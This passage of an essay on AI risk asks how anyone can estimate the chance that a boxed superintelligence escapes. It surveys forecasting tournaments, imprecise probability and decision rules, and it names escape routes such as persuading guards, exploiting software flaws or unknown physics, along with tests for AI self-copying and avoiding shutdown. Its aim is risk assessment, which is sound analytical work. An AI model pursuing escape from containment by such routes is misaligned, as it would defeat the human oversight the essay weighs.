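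The essayist argues that averaging over many hypotheses need not make the estimate more stable, because a change of language can favour or penalize whole groups of hypotheses together. Suppose the risk is 90% under one group and 1% under the other. If one language favours the first group by 1,000 to 1 and another favours the second by the same amount, the two averages are about 89.9% and 1.1%. The arithmetic is right, but the essayist assumes that real frameworks differ this much. The translation limit sets only a maximum for that difference, and nobody has written either view as a program and measured its length.

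The same news can move people's estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a new AI finds a large number of unknown software flaws. One camp may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and the other that the warning will lead governments to act in time. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that neither side has to make a mistake for their estimates to move further apart. This happens exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person with the higher estimate and below 1 for the person with the lower one. In one of their examples, two experts give a political party a 5/12 and a 7/12 chance of winning an election. After learning who won the primaries, they move to 1/3 and 2/3, because the first thinks the party chose its weaker candidate and the second thinks it chose its stronger one.

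The essayist treats the gap between two camps as a random walk, in which some news narrows the gap and some widens it. Estimates of 10% and one in a million, for example, differ by a factor of about 100,000 in odds, or roughly 17 doublings. If each piece of news halves or doubles the gap and 40% of the news widens it, the gap should close after about 85 pieces on average. At 49% it would take about 850, and above 50% the gap will tend to grow. The essayist gives no measurement of this proportion for AI, so the argument only explains how permanent disagreement could arise.

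### Partial identification

The essayist borrows a term from the econometrician Charles Manski for this situation. A quantity is *point-identified* if enough data of the kind available would determine its value, and *partially identified* if even unlimited data of that kind would only narrow it to a range.

Surveys with missing answers are a simple case. Suppose 80% of people answer a yes-or-no question and 30% of those say yes, so that 24% of the whole sample has said yes. The true share is 24% if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 44% if they would all have said yes. Asking ten times as many people makes both figures more precise but doesn't bring them closer together. Narrowing the gap requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer, or a way to get answers from them.

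Suppose testers of a box can imitate 90% of the attempts that a superintelligence would make, and all of those attempts fail. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then between 0 and 10%, depending on how many of the attempts that nobody can imitate would succeed. A million more tests of the same kind would not narrow this range. In practice, the testers would also have to guess the 90% figure.

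### Whether present knowledge is enough

A reader of the essay objected that inhabitants of a planet never hit by a meteor could still use physics to work out what a huge one would do. The reader argued that the same is true of AI, because people who argue about it appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and politics, and the world already contains more than enough such facts for an ideal reasoner to overcome any prior. The reader added that such a reasoner could even simulate a million civilizations building superintelligence.

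The essayist accepted the meteor case because its mechanism is known, but replied that even a lot of data may not distinguish between the hypotheses. If two theories of AI risk predict the present world equally well, observing it can't help anyone choose between them. Unlimited computing power wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

The reader seems right that real theories of AI risk rarely predict the present equally well. Some people expected AI to stay weak for decades, and others expected it to behave badly in tests only if somebody told it to. Anyone who was wrong can add an exception to their theory, but under the essayist's own rule each exception lowers the theory's prior by making it longer. The essayist also claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. This is true only of theories in which the danger depends on something that hasn't happened yet.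 If a theory gives a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of a thousand safe years is about 1 in 23,000, so a thousand safe years would be strong evidence against it.

The essayist has the better argument about unknown physics. Simulating a civilization or a sealed room requires the true laws of nature, and Cohen and the commenter disagreed about what those laws are.

### Is escape like an asteroid or like AI doom?

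The essayist argues that nobody can define "permanent loss of humanity's potential" in a way that a program could check, because no finite stretch of history proves that humanity will never recover. This argument doesn't apply to escape from a box, which is easier to define. "A working copy of the AI is running on an outside computer within a year" will be true or false by the end of the year, even if nobody knows which.

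How closely the rest of the argument resembles the asteroid case depends on the escape channel. Known physics is much like it, because everyone uses the same equations for how a signal passes through a wall. In software, experts agree on what a flaw is and how an attacker uses one, but not on how many flaws a superintelligence would find. Persuasion is further from the asteroid case, since psychologists have measured its effects but have no agreed theory to predict how they grow with the persuader's ability.

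Escape through unknown physics raises two questions. The first, whether a new force acts on ordinary matter, is close to the asteroid case. Physicists agree about what the searches that Carroll describes would detect, and a positive result would move their estimates in the same direction. The second is what a superintelligence could infer and build from inside a box. Physicists have no agreed account of this, and it was the subject of most of the remaining disagreement between the confident and the cautious person. So the essay's argument applies less to the physics than to the superintelligence's ability, which affects every channel.

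### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument brings people's estimates of risks of this kind closer together. From June to October 2022, 89 experts on various global risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, made predictions, explained them and tried to persuade each other. Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, it paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

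According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so a general outlook on danger probably explains part of the difference.

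Few people changed their minds. The median odds of extinction differed by a factor of about six, and four months of paid argument didn't close the gap, though it was far smaller than the factor of 100,000 in the box example. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

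Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, they described large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week. One wished the teams had held calls. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusual. The tournament is therefore good evidence that written argument among strangers changes few minds, but weaker evidence about argument in general.

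By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both had underestimated AI progress. The experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts had also given higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the results on three other AI tests. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four results, and multiplying the ratios, favours the experts by about 65 to 1. The true ratio is much lower because the results all come from the same burst of progress and so aren't independent. They also concern how fast AI improves, not how dangerous it is.

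The institute also checked whether people who made better short-range forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risks, and found correlations close to zero for every risk. So a builder can't use the tournament's scores to decide whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists more about 2100, and the scores are even less useful for deciding whom to trust about a boxed AI's chance of escape.

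### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The institute's next project addressed many of the complaints about the format. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Eleven were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

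The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that drop came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of the AI model GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

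Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates the most. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best crux for narrowing the gap was whether the testing organization METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the pair of participants the institute used as typical, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

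The figure is so low partly for a mathematical reason. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If they expected the answer to move their estimate in one direction on average, they would have moved it already. In one of the institute's illustrations, a sceptic whose estimate is 1% gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. Their estimate would rise to 3.37% if it did and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, for a weighted average of 1%.

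The groups also differed in what would change their minds. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI share human goals, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of AI seeking power or of new lethal technologies. Broader assumptions lay behind these differences. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what humans did to other large animals, which Freitas-Groff used as the reference class for one of his highest figures. *Why They Disagree* likewise finds that public disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions, not morals.

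Adversarial collaborations do better in other fields. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and about 41% that it was complicated. Those researchers could usually test their disagreement by running a study together. People can't do that when they disagree about what will happen by 2100 or about a superintelligence that nobody has built.

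*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer project that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the summer of 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. So superforecasters, who were less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, were slightly more worried about this smaller disaster. These were different people answering a different question, so their agreement doesn't show that argument brought the estimates together. They more likely agreed because infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, the causes they mentioned most often, have familiar mechanisms and a historical record.

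The experts' estimates also depended heavily on how fast AI improves. Their median probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some of their uncertainty should therefore shrink by 2030, as the pace of progress becomes clear. On a related dispute, however, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) predicts that experts will keep disagreeing about human-level AI until it arrives or clearly fails to.

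### Observations that would count

The essayist proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Agreeing only that the event is necessary isn't enough, because their estimates will move further apart if one camp sees it as a warning that people will heed and the other sees it as the first step toward the catastrophe.

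For escape from a box, the confident and the cautious person could probably agree on the following.

| Channel | Would raise both estimates | Would lower both estimates | Neither would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A present AI often persuades trained guards to break a rule they promised to keep, and the transcripts are public | Several generations of more capable AI do no better against such guards | A guard's own confidence |
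| Software | An AI gets out of a system that independent inspectors had judged closed | Much stronger AIs, told to try, keep failing against systems of the same design | A run in which the AI never tried |
| Known physics | Inspectors measure a bigger leak than the builders calculated | Separate teams search for overlooked routes and find none | A repeat of the same calculation with the same assumptions |
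| Unknown physics | Physicists find a new force that could carry a usable signal through a wall | New searches tighten the limits on such forces | Another year without a detected signal |

The table omits the news that AI has found thousands of flaws in ordinary software, because the two people might read it in opposite ways, one thinking of the attacker who finds the flaws and the other of the builder who fixes them.

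The confident person also has to avoid the mistake that Hickman's imaginary sceptic made about the power grid. Suppose they put the chance of escape at one in a million and say that a certain observation would raise it to one in a thousand. They can then give that observation at most a one in a thousand chance of happening.

Colbourn and titotal disagreed about what a superintelligence could infer from inside the box, and none of the observations about unknown physics in the table would help with that question. Researchers could test it indirectly by removing every trace of some known physical effect from an AI's training data, giving the AI a limited set of observations and seeing whether it works out the effect. Suppose the cautious person and the confident person agree beforehand that success has a 50% chance if a superintelligence could infer an unknown effect from inside a box, and a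 5% chance if it couldn't. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 10. It would raise the cautious person's probability that a superintelligence could do this from 30% to about 81%, and the confident person's from 0.1% to about 1%. Three independent successes would raise the confident person's probability to about 50%.

A failure would change the estimates much less. Its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.95, or a little over a half, so the cautious person's estimate would fall only to about 18% and the confident person's to about 0.05%. Colbourn could also fairly object that the AI in the test wasn't a superintelligence.

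## Ranges, refusals and decisions without an agreed number

Someone who finds every figure for the chance of escape arbitrary can give a range instead, or refuse to give any estimate. Philosophers and statisticians have a theory of ranges, in which refusing is equivalent to giving the range from 0 to 1. But a builder still has to decide whether to switch the AI on, so a range is useful only with a rule for acting on it.

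### What a range of credences means

Scott Alexander gives 50% both to a fair coin and to a wholly mysterious process with two outcomes. Supporters of imprecise probability, including the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley, think the two cases call for different beliefs. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, illustrates this with urns of a hundred marbles. One urn holds fifty black and fifty white marbles, so the evidence justifies a credence of exactly 50% that a random marble is black. Another holds black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, so any exact figure goes beyond the evidence. On this view, even a person with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on one number for the second urn.

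The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a person's beliefs as a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and the person definitely believes one thing is more likely than another only if all the members agree. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes's rule. Suppose the members' probabilities that a box leaks range from one in a billion to one in 1,000. An inspection then finds no leak, and all the members consider that result ten times as probable if the box is sound as if it leaks. The new range is roughly one in ten billion to one in 10,000, which still spans six orders of magnitude.

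Ranges can also explain choices that no single probability can. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". With exact probabilities, the first preference implies that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. A person whose credence in blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 can have both preferences by choosing the bet with known odds each time. A builder might similarly be more willing to accept a measured risk of 1 in 10,000 than a guessed risk of the same size.

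### Turning down a certain profit

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person's credences are never ranges. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%, and they know they are about to be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather.

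The committee disagrees about each bet. Bet A is worth $12.50 on average to the member at 10% and −$5 to the member at 80%. Bet B is worth −$7.50 to the first and $10 to the second. So it seems the person may reasonably refuse A and then B, giving up the guaranteed $5 from taking both. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both, because A is worth taking at any figure below 60% and B at any figure above 40%.

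Elga considers and rejects several solutions. If the person bets according to the midpoint of their range, 45%, they are acting on an exact number after all. If refusing A narrows their range to between 60% and 80%, they will take B, but by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho could make someone more confident of rain. They could also plan to take B after refusing A, but Elga argues that a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat B differently because they turned down an earlier bet.

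In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that one of the rules he had dismissed escapes his argument, though it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. The rule scores each option by the lowest expected value any committee member gives it, and tells a person to choose the option with the highest score. Someone who follows it and looks ahead will see that taking A leads to taking B and a certain $5, while refusing A leads to nothing. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong in any case. In *Credal Dilemmas*, Sarah Moss (2014) goes further and treats choices made one after another as evidence in favour of ranges.

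The objection isn't very serious for a box, since nobody is likely to offer its builder a matched pair of bets on escape. The builder still needs to choose a decision rule, because different rules lead to different decisions from the same range.

### A range that never narrows

The other main objection, belief inertia, bears directly on the claim that the chance of escape can't be estimated at all. Suppose a committee includes every probability between 0 and 1 that a box leaks. Evidence then arrives that is $K$ times as probable if the box is sound as if it leaks. A member who started at $q$ moves to $r$, where

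$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{1}{K} \times \frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{Kr}{1 - r + Kr}.$$

For every $r$ between 0 and 1, the second equation gives a $q$ between 0 and 1. The committee started with a member at every such $q$, so it ends with a member at every $r$, and the range is still 0 to 1. If $K$ is 1,000, the member at 50% falls to about 0.1%. But the member at 99.9% falls only to about 50%, and the member at 99.9999% only to 99.9%. A $K$ of a trillion would leave the range just as wide. Alarming evidence, such as the discovery of an open network connection, would also leave it unchanged unless the evidence logically proved that the box leaked.

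Every member is less worried after the clean inspection, so the committee has learned something. But anyone who decides by looking only at the ends of the range will make the same decision as before.

Joyce accepts this result for extreme cases. He writes, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," because learning requires some prior view of what the data would mean. This fits the catch-all hypothesis about physics, because it has no definite likelihood ratio, but it fits physics in general less well, because Carroll's argument specifies how new forces on ordinary matter would show up in experiments.

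Vallinder argues that inertia affects far more beliefs than Joyce allows. If a committee must include every member that the evidence doesn't exclude, people will have a range from 0 to 1 for almost everything that their evidence neither proves nor refutes. Yet people exclude values in everyday life. Vallinder has a friend who loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, a few times in the past year. A 0.1% chance that the friend will have it tonight seems too low and 90% seems too high, although no known objective chance rules out either figure. So escape can't be declared impossible to estimate just because the evidence doesn't dictate a number, since the same reasoning would mean that nobody could estimate the chance of the friend eating phaal tonight.

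Most defenders of ranges reply that a person should leave some members out of the committee. Walley thought that a range from 0 to 1 was a trivial model of complete ignorance, but that people could learn from a slightly narrower range. The philosopher Susanna Rinard holds that 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. However, Vallinder proves that for a series of trials, narrowing the starting range isn't enough. If the members start between 10% and 90%, some may change so little in response to evidence that the committee still covers that whole range after any finite number of trials.

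A formula in Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, makes the role of stubbornness clear. A member starts with credence $\gamma$ that the next trial ends in escape, and treats this opinion as worth $\lambda$ trials of experience. After $s$ escapes in $n$ trials, that member's credence is

$$\frac{\lambda\gamma + s}{\lambda + n}.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 for every member and $\gamma$ takes every value between 0 and 1. After 1,000 trials without an escape, no member's estimate is above 10/1,010, or about 1%, so the range has narrowed greatly. If $\lambda$ is a million instead, the highest estimates are still about 99.9%.

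Someone who wants beliefs to reflect only evidence may object to any limit on $\lambda$, because the evidence doesn't determine it. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* makes the same objection to cutting off the ends of the range, and prefers the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system. But Kyburg took probabilities from known frequencies in reference classes, and a boxed superintelligence has no agreed reference class. Other repairs would remove committee members who had given the observed evidence a very low probability. Vallinder points out that the result could then depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, finds a similar fault in inertia itself, since a person's beliefs may depend on whether they thought of a new hypothesis before or after seeing the evidence. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise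 Credences*, proposes requirements on the committee as a whole instead of on each member.

None of these repairs would by itself narrow the range for a boxed superintelligence. No trials have taken place, so $n$ and $s$ are both 0 and the formula returns $\gamma$ whatever $\lambda$ is. Anyone who wants to start with a range narrower than 0 to 1 has to rely on comparisons with other cases or on arguments from physics.

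### Averaging over orders of magnitude

People can also turn a range into a single number by giving each value a weight and taking the average. Carr (2019) argues that exact credences, together with uncertainty about what one ought to believe, can do the work that ranges were supposed to do. But the average can be surprisingly high when the values differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a builder has 10% credence that the right figure for escape is one in 100, and 90% credence that it is one in a billion. The average is

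$$0.1 \times 10^{-2} + 0.9 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the pessimistic figure. If the optimistic figure were zero, the average would fall by only about one part in a million, but if the weight on the pessimistic figure fell from 10% to 1%, the average would fall tenfold.

In a thought experiment called the humble cosmologist paradox, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the chance that our world is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea, but when pressed for numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the right figure is between $10^{-100}$ and $10^{-99}$, a 1% chance that it is between $10^{-99}$ and $10^{-98}$, and so on up to 1. The journalist then reports in a headline that the cosmologist puts the chance of a shutdown at 1 in 230. That is the correct average of his estimates, about 0.43%, but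 the cosmologist is horrified. His median was $10^{-50}$, and he had only meant that he didn't know.

The thought experiment continues with a machine that would certainly prevent a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Going by the average, the cosmologist should switch it on, because that would cut the risk of doom by more than three quarters. Most people would think this mad, given no evidence that anybody is running a simulation.

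However, the journalist is right about how probabilities combine. Suppose that one box design in ten lets an AI out one time in 100, and that the other nine practically never do. If 10,000 builders each pick a design at random, about ten of them will have an escape, or one in 1,000, even though the typical design is safe. The problem with the cosmologist's answer is that his weights don't come from any evidence. He arbitrarily chose $10^{-100}$ as the lowest possible figure, and if he had spread his credence evenly down to $10^{-1000}$ instead, the average would have been about 1 in 2,300.

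*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, argues that averages mislead people about AI risk. It divides the path to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI into six steps. In a survey, 42 people estimated the probability of each step, and their average answers multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the risk of catastrophe, they gave 23.2% on average. The essay's own best estimate, which accounts for the uncertainty in each step, is only 1.6%, and it concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

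A simpler case shows how the two kinds of figure can differ so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. There is a 25% chance that both probabilities are 99%, which makes the risk about 98%. There is a 50% chance that one is 99% and the other 1%, which makes the risk about 1%, and a 25% chance that both are 1%, which makes it 0.01%. The median risk is about 1%, but the average, which is the overall chance of catastrophe, is 25%, even though we would probably live in a world where the risk is about 1% or less.

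Someone who has to decide today whether to take the risk should use the average, provided the weights have some basis. The essay's case for looking at the whole spread is much stronger when there is time to investigate. The essay recommends spending more resources on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and the same advice suits the builder in the first example. A study that could distinguish a box with a one-in-100 chance of escape from one with a one-in-a-billion chance would be extremely valuable, which the average alone doesn't show.

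### When a range is enough to decide

Suppose that running the AI brings a benefit $B$ and that an escape would cause a loss $L$. The expected gain is $B - pL$, where $p$ is the chance of escape, so running it is worthwhile only if

$$p < \frac{B}{L}.$$

If $L$ is a million times $B$, then $p$ has to be below one in a million for the expected loss to be smaller than the benefit. Someone whose range runs from one in a billion to one in ten million doesn't need to narrow it, because even at the top of the range the expected loss is a tenth of the benefit. If the range reaches one in 1,000, the expected loss at the top is 1,000 times the benefit, and the threshold alone doesn't determine what to do.

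People can also agree on a decision while disagreeing about the number. After accepting the evidence on new forces, the confident and the cautious person put the chance of escape through unknown physics at $5 \times 10^{-12}$ and $8 \times 10^{-7}$. Both figures are below the threshold of one in a million, so neither person would keep the AI switched off because of unknown physics alone. They would still have to add the chances of escape through other channels, and either persuasion or software alone could easily take the total above the threshold.

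The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company worth $1 trillion that expects to gain $10 billion from an AI can lose at most 100 times what it expects to gain. If it considers only its own losses, it will accept any chance of escape below 1 in 100, even if the loss to everybody else would justify a threshold of 1 in a million.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Counting everyone who might ever live, rather than only people alive today, could make $L$ a billion times larger, which would lower a threshold of one in a million to one in $10^{15}$. Any safety argument may be unsound, so none could bring a reasonable person's estimate that low unless that person already thought escape almost impossible. With a large enough $L$, the rule forbids every box and nearly everything else that might conceivably end humanity.

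This is Pascal's mugging again. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make up for it. If a critic uses the same argument against a box, its builder can answer by describing an equally terrible disaster that only the boxed AI might prevent.

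There may be no comfortable solution. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas ask us to imagine something like this. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of life, and can exchange it for a ticket that offers ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. They can then exchange that one for a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous chance, and so on. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is about 2 in $10^{22}$. Making every trade is reckless, but stopping at some point means turning down a vastly better prize because of a tiny extra risk, which seems too timid. The only way to avoid both is to hold that the last ticket is not better than the first, even though each ticket is better than the one before.

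The philosopher Bradley Monton accepts some timidity and argues that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, with a cutoff that each person may choose within reason. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. A cutoff lets people refuse the mugger, but whether a risk falls below it depends on how they divide up the risk. If a box has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each day, a builder who uses Buffon's cutoff can ignore the risk every day, even though the chance of failure over ten years is about 3.6%. The builder should consider the whole ten years, and perhaps every other box in the world too, but it isn't clear where to stop.

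For a real box, the puzzle mainly concerns escape through unknown physics. Few people would put the chance of escape through persuasion or badly configured software low enough to ignore, so the ordinary threshold works for those routes without special treatment of tiny probabilities.

### Rules that need no single probability

Suppose again that $L$ is a million times $B$ and that the range for $p$ runs from one in a billion to one in 1,000. The builder could also run a weaker AI, which would bring 0.3 of the benefit and have one ten-thousandth of the chance of escaping. For simplicity, an escape by either AI costs $L$. The expected gains at each end of the range are then:

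| Option | If $p$ is one in a billion | If $p$ is one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the superintelligence | $0.999B$ | $-999B$ |
| Run the weaker AI | $0.3B$ | $0.2B$ |
| Run neither | 0 | 0 |

Under the strictest form of the maximin rule, the builder judges each option by its worst possible outcome, however improbable. Either AI might escape, so the builder should run neither. Evidence of safety would change that decision only if it showed that escape was impossible. The rule is also useless if running neither AI could end equally badly.

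The rule Elga conceded to his opponents is a milder form of maximin, which compares the lowest expected values in the table and favours the weaker AI. To run the superintelligence instead of nothing, the builder has to show that even the highest estimate in the range is below one in a million. But a critic can then block the project by getting one high estimate into the range, so people need a standard for which estimates are reasonable enough to include.

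Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, when they agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This doesn't require anyone to prove an activity safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution can forbid every option, because regulation and inaction carry risks too. For example, if leaving the AI switched off means a disease goes uncured, someone could demand proof that leaving it off is safe.

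A builder who cares about robustness looks for an option that does tolerably well across the whole range, and here would choose the weaker AI. That choice gives up about $0.7B$ compared with running the superintelligence if the optimistic end is right, and avoids a loss of about $999B$ if the pessimistic end is right. Whoever proposes an option has to show that its results are acceptable at both ends. This should be easier for the weaker AI, because researchers can test one like it but can't test a superintelligence before somebody builds one.

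Levi's rule is more permissive. An option is acceptable if at least one committee member considers it the best and it meets further conditions that depend on the person's values. If those conditions don't exclude running the superintelligence, the builder may run it, because the member whose estimate is one in a billion considers that the best option. A critic then has to rule out every estimate low enough to support running it.

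Averaging the estimates doesn't put the burden of proof on either side in advance, but in practice the burden would fall mostly on the builder, because the pessimistic estimate dominates the average. A builder who gives some credence to a one-in-100 chance of escape has to reduce that credence below 1 in 10,000 before the average can fall below one in a million. A cutoff for small probabilities also requires the builder to show that the risk is below it, but once the builder has shown this, nobody has to consider how bad an escape would be.

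### What an unreliable estimate can justify

As the reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor implied, unreliable numbers undermine confidence in safety as much as confidence in danger. When the possible loss is a million times the benefit, running the AI is worthwhile only if $p$ is below one in a million. A builder who says that nobody can estimate $p$ can't also claim to know that it is that low, so not knowing $p$ is usually a reason to leave the AI off.

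It isn't automatically a reason for a government to ban such AIs. A ban would also hurt some people, and they can reasonably ask for evidence too. The threshold also changes if leaving the AI off is dangerous. Suppose that running it would reduce the chance of some other catastrophe, as bad as an escape, by 1 in 1,000. The benefit is then at least a thousandth of $L$, and running the AI is worthwhile for any $p$ up to 1 in 1,000. But that reduction is also an estimate about a superintelligence nobody has built, so a builder who relies on it must defend it to the same standard as critics who estimate the chance of escape.
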